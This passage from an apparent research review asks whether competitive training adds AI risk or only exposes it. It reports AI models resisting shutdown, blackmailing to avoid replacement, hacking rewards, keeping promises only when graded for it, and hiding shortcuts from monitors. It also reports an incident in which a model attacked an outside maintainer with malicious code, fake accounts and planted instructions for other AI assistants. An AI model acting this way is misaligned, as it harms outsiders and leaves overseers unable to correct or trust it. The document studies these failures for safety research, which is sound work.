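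These findings limit what we can conclude from experiments on competition, because El and Zou went through their training data only once and the self-play studies mostly used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Even if such models behaved well outside their contests, larger ones trained for longer might not. A company would also have less reason to stop training early if its sales model were still gaining customers.

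Some of the apparent spread of misalignment may come from superficial features of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments that repeatedly trained models towards misalignment and back again. The researchers reproduced emergent misalignment, but its strength depended heavily on details of the dataset. Models had also seemed to recover quickly with a little corrective training, but most of this effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for answer length. A comparison of competitive and cooperative training would need similar controls, because sales pitches and helpful advice differ in length and style as well as purpose.

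Researchers disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) disputes the idea that training on one trait brings out a whole persona. The researchers compared the original model's internal representations of test questions and training examples. The closer a question was to the training examples, the more harmful the trained model's answers tended to be, with an average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They found no general direction of misalignment shared by different models, and concluded that the effect is fundamentally different from a change of persona.

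If competitive training spreads in the same way, it should mostly affect situations that resemble the contest. A model trained to win customers might be more likely to exaggerate in a job application than to try to seize a power station. Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans found that training a model to play one game selfishly made it more selfish in others, which fits this pattern because the new situations were still games. This pattern would make a general tendency to try to dominate people less likely, but a model might still resist being shut down if it treated the attempt as another contest.

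Ordinary safety tests could miss misbehavior in a model trained to win. *Conditional misalignment* reports that common remedies, including further training on harmless data, can leave models that answer ordinary questions well but misbehave when a question contains cues from their original training. For a model trained to win, those cues might be a score, a ranking or a named opponent. Researchers could test for this by giving the model the same task with and without a rival. For example, they could compare how it reports its own mistakes to a colleague with how it reports them to someone deciding whether to replace it with a competitor.

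## Whether competition only exposes a risk already present

A model trained to win may seem more dangerous than a helpful one only because its faults are easier to see. On this view, competitive training exposes a danger that cooperative training hides, without adding any of its own, and the warning could make people safer. This is right only if AIs that never trained against a rival are about as dangerous as those that did, and if competitive training makes the danger easier to notice.

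### Power-seeking without a rival

Developers train general-purpose models largely to follow instructions and help users, so power-seeking in these models is evidence that the risk doesn't depend on competitive training. But the tests below don't compare these models with matched models trained to compete, so they can't show how much risk competitive training would add.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven tasks of the kind a remote office worker might do. Each task had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, which the rules usually forbade. In one task, an agent had to keep a cloud service running on too small a budget. It could ask for a budget extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In other tasks, the shortcut was to disable controls that were about to shut down a machine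 the agent was using.

The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Google models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Blocking the official procedure raised the number of shortcuts from 4 in 210 runs to 37, but telling the models that success was critical made no difference.

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested whether AI models would seek power that a task didn't require. Seven models administered a Linux computer through 2,800 tasks, sometimes under a warning that they would be terminated if they passed fewer than 70% of the tests. An example of power-seeking would be creating a read-only account for an auditor, as instructed, but also taking permanent control of the machine. After correcting for errors by the language models that judged the runs, the researchers estimated that between 0 and about 5% of each model's behaviour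 was power-seeking. The judges detected every case when the instructions explicitly called for power-seeking, so the low estimates probably aren't due to an insensitive test. Exploiting flaws in the tests and resisting changes to goals were both more pronounced than power-seeking.

These rates describe finished models. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 points in its training to see how the rate changed. They used InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 prompts about conduct such as evading shutdown, copying oneself and hiding unwanted behaviour. GPT-4o judged whether each answer expressed reasoning toward such conduct.

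| Stage of training | Answers with instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|
| After imitating examples | 25.0% |
| After learning from preferences between answers | 38.2% |
| Peak during training on tasks with checkable answers | 46.1% |
| End of training on tasks with checkable answers | 11.8% |

Learning from preferences is the stage most like training to please people, and the rate of instrumental reasoning rose during that stage. But 18 prompts changed in one direction and 8 in the other, and chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in 13. Tasks with checkable answers are the neutral case because there is nobody to beat or please. The rate rose early in that stage, then fell well below where it had started. It also fell in a larger version of the model, from 35.5% to 22.4%. More training therefore doesn't always produce more instrumental reasoning, although a simple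 reading of instrumental convergence might suggest that it would. The evidence is limited because the benchmark measures what a model writes, not what it does, and a second judge's labels matched GPT-4o's only 69% of the time.

In 2025, Anthropic placed models in fictional companies where they faced obstacles to their goals, including the threat of replacement. In a summary reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Anthropic reported that models from every major provider it tested showed at least some willingness to do serious harm. They engaged in blackmail, corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios, actions that could lead to someone's death. Anthropic called this "agentic misalignment" and said at the time that it knew of no such case in real use. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that the models' behaviour in these experiments depended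 partly on whether they thought they were being tested.

Experiments on shutdown are also hard to interpret. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes one in which models were told to shut down while working through mathematics problems. Some overwrote the shutdown command, occasionally even after explicit instructions not to. But a later analysis that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite attributed much of this behaviour to ambiguous instructions. A model told both to finish the problems and to shut down may simply prioritize the wrong instruction.

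### Approval and rewards without an opponent

Training without any contest between messages can also produce misconduct resembling the deceptive sales pitches in *Moloch's Bargain*. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models to satisfy simulated users. Half of the users approved of responsible advice, and the other half rewarded the model for encouraging them to do something harmful. In the second group, a 23-year-old aspiring fashion model was thinking of taking up smoking to stay thin. A trained model told this user to "Go for it!", but suggested relaxation techniques and seeing a doctor when a cautious new parent asked about smoking.

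The models had learned to treat users differently according to what each would reward. This supports the suspicion that at least some of the dishonesty in El and Zou's contests came from judges who reward bad answers rather than from rivals. It also shows that training models to please people can harm the people it is meant to help.

Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how training scores a task. As Eshuijs and colleagues recount, a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models that learned to hack rewards in the company's real training environments became misaligned more generally. The misalignment appeared both in safety evaluations and in realistic tasks where the models acted as agents. More varied safety training and inoculation prompting each reduced it. This resembles emergent misalignment from narrow training, but it began with ordinary reinforcement learning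 that used a faulty score. A developer could make the same scoring mistake when training either a helper or a competitor.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues studied how such a tendency might develop. They took two versions of OpenAI's o3 model, one from early in its reinforcement learning and one from late, both before any safety training. They trained some copies of each version on invented documents in which the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work, rewarded finishing the task at any cost. They trained other copies on documents in which it rewarded honesty. They then gave every copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

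| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so the later model's honesty depended much more on what it believed would score well, even though it had no opponent. A system that keeps its promises only while a grader rewards it for doing so could be dangerous once it has enough power to ignore the grader or take control of the scoring.

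### The July test of Claude Mythos 5

The best-documented misconduct by a capable assistant occurred during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately uses permissive conditions to find out what models can do. In July 2026, AISI asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. The model had access to the real internet, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations.

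In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to reach the data through software maintained by someone unconnected to the test. It submitted malicious code to the project, then created several fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. It also planted instructions meant to trick other AI coding assistants. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tried to find out why the model did this. During the original run, the model had described the maintainer as a simulated character. The researchers took the model's summary of its earlier work and inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation or asked it directly about the situation.

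After about four added facts about who would be harmed, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The model's stated reasons were often poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI assistant, but a human who uses AI to write code would have the same file. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to complete the task, though they had little information about how Anthropic trained the model.

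Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking challenges to test whether other models would do the same. Each began with a summary of failed attempts, so that attacking an outsider would look like a way to make progress.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main stated reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
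| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 had the same score for different reasons. If GPT-5.5 refrained mainly because it expected the attack to fail, a more skilful model with the same attitude might go ahead. GPT-6 Astra's score is harder to interpret because in 89% of runs it stated that the results it saw were fabricated.

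Models also differed widely in Anthropic's own replays. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs from one point in the transcript, compared with 0–13% for three other models. All four are general-purpose models, so models "trained to help" can vary widely in risk.

### When AIs cooperate with each other

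Cooperation can make AI agents behave worse toward people outside their team. Shen, Zhu and colleagues, in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks. In ten tasks based on US enforcement actions, the AI advised a client whose profits conflicted with other people's welfare. In the other two, it wrote software with a similar conflict, such as a news recommender that had to attract views without spreading misinformation.

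The teams scored higher on the business goal and lower on ethics than the single agents in all 12 tasks. In one task, a bank wanted to make more money from consumer loans. The single agent, Claude Opus 4.1, refused to target the most profitable customers on the grounds that this was predatory lending. A team of agents running on the same model proposed finding customers in low-income areas and automatically offering to refinance their loans, and planned how to minimise attention from regulators. On scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35.

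Dividing the work seems to explain part of the difference. Agents assigned to financial projections or web searches focused on their own tasks, and in the software teams no agent tracked the ethical goal for the whole system. Some agents raised ethical concerns, but others ignored their emails or left them out of later conversations.

The result shows that cooperative behaviour among AIs doesn't guarantee good behaviour towards people. It doesn't show what cooperative training does to a model's goals, because the agents didn't compete for a reward and the researchers changed how the agents worked together, not how they were trained. The gap was much smaller for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had specifically tested for safety as an agent, and for models from other companies, which started from a lower ethical baseline.

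### Power or persistence?

Much of this misconduct involves no attempt to gain lasting power. An agent seeks power when it acquires control that would be useful beyond its current task, or protects its ability to keep acting. An over-persistent agent breaks rules to finish a task it should have abandoned. The same act can fit both descriptions, since hacking an account may help the agent finish its task and also leave it in control of the account. The two behaviors differ in whether the agent would still try to keep that control after the task was over.

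Anthropic's blackmail experiments come closest to showing a pursuit of power, because some of the models acted to prevent their own replacement. The unnecessary privileges in Azarm and colleagues' tests also fit that description, though they were rare. In *Instrumental Choices*, the agents usually did things like disabling a shutdown control to get a job done, even though this looks like self-preservation. The researchers confirmed 83 cases in which an agent took a shortcut to complete its task, and in 74 of them it had tried the official procedure first.

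Mythos 5's attack on the maintainer, though severe, looks like over-persistence. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* describes an earlier incident that looks similar. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke the machine it was supposed to hack, which made its task impossible. It tried to exit the task eight times but couldn't. It then found an outside organisation's computer, took administrator access and collected passwords. An agent that valued staying in operation would have had little reason to try to quit.

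The teams that recommended predatory loans and the models that encouraged smoking did harm, but they did not seek control for themselves. So the evidence that AIs can be dangerous without competitive training is strong for misconduct in general but weaker for attempts at domination. An over-persistent agent with an open-ended task and enough ability could still end up dominating people, because it would always have more to do and people might always be in its way. But an over-persistent agent that finished its task would have no reason to keep fighting people, unlike an agent that wanted them to lose.

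### Whether rivalry gives early warning

If a competitor AI and a helper AI had the same dangerous tendency, people might well discover it in the competitor first. They expect a competitor to act against them, so they read its messages sceptically, limit its access and notice when it gains an advantage. A helper is polite and usually useful, so its users may stop checking its work and treat a serious failure as an honest mistake.

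Training an AI to help people can also reward it for hiding its faults. *AI Deception* (2025), a research survey, argues that a misaligned system can often earn higher rewards by concealing its objectives, and that models may learn to appear aligned instead of being aligned. Højmark and colleagues explain that a model whose goal is its grader's approval will behave identically to one whose goals match its developers' intentions, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. Good behaviour during that time is therefore equally strong evidence for both.

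Asking a helpful model what it thinks doesn't solve the problem. In the replays of the July incident, six of seven models often continued the attack even in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. This mismatch between words and actions depended somewhat on the question, and only three models clearly showed it when the researchers just asked whether the maintainer was real. Reading a model's reasoning may not help either. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed a similar incident at the company, because the model's mistaken reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

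A contest can expose faults in a model that never trained to compete. *Lessons from a Chimp* describes agents told to play chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human player. They occasionally altered the board in their favour, especially after learning that they couldn't win by normal play. The contest revealed a willingness to cheat that the agents already had. But the agents in *Instrumental Choices* also broke rules more often when honest success was impossible, and they had no opponent. An impossible task may therefore reveal this willingness as well as a contest does.

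A fault in an AI trained to compete is a useful early warning only if an AI trained to help has the same fault. Competition might cause different failures. A competitor might use resources to hurt an opponent, while a helper might encourage a user's bad habits or attack a stranger to finish a job. A developer who removed the competitor's fault could then be too confident that the helper had no others. A developer who inferred from a hostile competitor that helpers were secretly hostile too could look for the wrong problem.

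Warning signs in one kind of helpful training don't reliably predict exploitation in another, even a similar one. In one of Eshuijs and colleagues' environments, the model played a life coach and was told in its instructions which users were insecure and easily persuaded. Larger models exploited these users less, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation. In another, the model was a general assistant and had to infer what users wanted to hear from their writing style. Larger models exploited these users more, with a correlation of 0.81. A developer who tested only the first environment would have wrongly concluded that larger models were safer in the second. Most standard safety benchmarks didn't predict the exploitation either.

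Competitive training might also make a danger harder to see. A player who reveals its plans usually loses, so games such as Werewolf reward the same concealment that would let a system evade a monitor. People are more suspicious of a rival, but competing against them can also give the system practice at seeming trustworthy.

The amount of misconduct that monitors catch can't show whether competition adds risk or only exposes it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a helper and a competitor each try to take power in 2% of runs, and that monitors catch a quarter of the helper's attempts and three quarters of the competitor's. They will catch the helper in 0.5% of runs and the competitor in 1.5%, so the competitor will look three times as dangerous, even though the helper's uncaught attempts are three times as common (1.5% of runs compared with 0.5%). Now suppose that the competitor makes an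 attempt in 6% of runs and monitors catch only a quarter. They will still catch it in 1.5% of runs but miss it in 4.5%. The monitors' records of the competitor look the same in both cases, although its uncaught attempts are nine times as common in the second.

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Counting only the openly discussed shortcuts would have greatly overestimated the improvement. The run did not involve rivalry, but the same thing could happen if a developer penalised a competitive model's hostile remarks. The remarks might disappear while the hostility remained, and the developer would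 lose the warning that competition was supposed to provide.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

Open hostility in a model trained to compete with humans doesn't show whether competition created the hostility or exposed it, because we would expect to see it in either case. A better test would look for hidden hostility in an otherwise identical model trained to help humans, and would remove the other reasons either model might have for doing harm.

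One option is to let a model pay to hurt a rival when it has nothing to gain. The model would meet an anonymous opponent once, with no ranking, no audience and no chance of retaliation. It could then give up c of its own points to destroy h of the opponent's. If it values its own points minus s times its opponent's, it will pay whenever

sh > c

Researchers could raise the number of points the model must give up until it refuses. A model that would give up 2 points to destroy 10, but not 3, has an s between 0.2 and 0.3. Researchers should also offer to destroy points that belong to nobody, since a model that gave up points for that would probably have misunderstood the game. Because this game has no ranking, it would avoid a weakness of *neuralFOMO*, in which the models had information about who was ahead.

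If competition creates spite, the competitively trained model should give up more points than the helper. If competition only exposes spite that was already there, the helper should give up about as many when it believes nobody is watching. Instrumental convergence alone predicts that neither model will give up points, because doing so brings no power.

Another test is whether harmful behaviour stops when power is useless. *Instrumental Choices* includes a similar comparison between two versions of each task. The rules allowed the shortcut in both versions, but it helped to complete the task in only one. The models took it 7.6 percentage points less often when it was useless, in about 1 run in 210 compared with 17 in 210. This is good evidence that they took the shortcut because it was useful. But since the rules allowed it in both versions, the comparison doesn't show whether usefulness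 would lead a model to disobey, and it doesn't test models trained to compete.

A proposed experiment would address the question more directly by varying both the kind of training and whether power is useful. Researchers would use the negotiation training suggested earlier, in which competitive copies of a model earn points for getting more than their partner and cooperative copies earn points for the total value of the deal. Each copy would then do unrelated office work, during which it could take over a human colleague's account against instructions. Control of the account would help the copy finish its work in half of the runs, but would achieve nothing in the other half because the work would already be complete.

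The table uses invented figures for the share of runs in which the model would take control under each view. Errors alone cause this in 1% of runs. The share rises when power is useful, to 20% if instrumental convergence is strong or 3% if it is weak. If competition creates a hostile motive, that motive independently causes the model to take control in another 15% of runs.

| View | Cooperative, power useless | Cooperative, power useful | Competitive, power useless | Competitive, power useful |
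|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence is strong and competition adds no motive | 1% | 20% | 1% | 20% |
| Convergence is strong and competition adds a motive | 1% | 20% | 16% | 32% |
| Convergence is weak and competition adds a motive | 1% | 3% | 16% | 18% |
| Convergence is weak and competition adds no motive | 1% | 3% | 1% | 3% |

The most informative result would be how often competitive models take control when power is useless to them. If they did so often and cooperative models rarely did, the difference would be hard to explain by instrumental convergence. The competitive models could still be repeating a habit of taking things that had worked in the negotiation game, so researchers would also need the pay-to-harm test to show that a model wanted its opponent to lose.

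If competition merely exposes a danger, models should act as predicted in the rows where competition adds no motive, but people should notice more of the competitive models' misconduct. Researchers could test this by recording what each model did to the account and separately asking a monitor to judge the run from the model's messages and reasoning. If competitors and helpers each took control in 20% of runs, but the monitor caught this in 15% of the competitors' runs and 5% of the helpers' runs, competition would have made the danger more visible without increasing it.

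The experiment should also give every model an honest way to stop. When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues repeated their blocked tasks with two Google models, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. That fell to 4 of 18 when the models had an approved way to report that they were stuck. A reminder of the rules had the same effect. An over-persistent agent should often accept the option to stop, which an agent seeking control for its own sake would have no reason to do.

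Matching the models' abilities would be difficult. If competitive training made a model better at planning or hacking, it might take control more often simply because it could. Researchers could compare copies at points in training where they scored equally on separate tests of planning and computer use, and make the account easy enough to take over that skill mattered little. Taking it over would still need to carry some risk or other drawback, because otherwise nearly every model might do it when power was useful, leaving little room for competitive training to raise the rate.

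The number of runs needed would depend on how common the behaviour was. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 20% and 32% at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 200 runs in each cell. Detecting a difference between 5% and 6% would take more than 8,000. They would also have to repeat the training several times, because even thousands of runs with one trained model would not show what the training usually produces.

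Models that recognise the test could spoil any of these comparisons. In AISI's simulated challenges, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of alignment in only 2% of runs, while newer Claude models considered this much more often and attacked less. Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell whether the newer models were better behaved or just better at recognising tests. A helper that had learned to please its graders could also pass by recognising the test, which would make competition look worse by comparison.

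The method that Højmark and colleagues used on o3 could help with this. Researchers could train some copies of both the helper and the competitor on documents indicating that graders reward taking control, and other copies on documents indicating that graders penalise it. If the helper left people in charge only when it believed graders wanted it to, its good behaviour in the main experiment would be much less reassuring. If the helper left them in charge under both beliefs, while the competitor took control under both, it would be much harder to argue that the two shared the same tendency and the competitor only showed it more openly.
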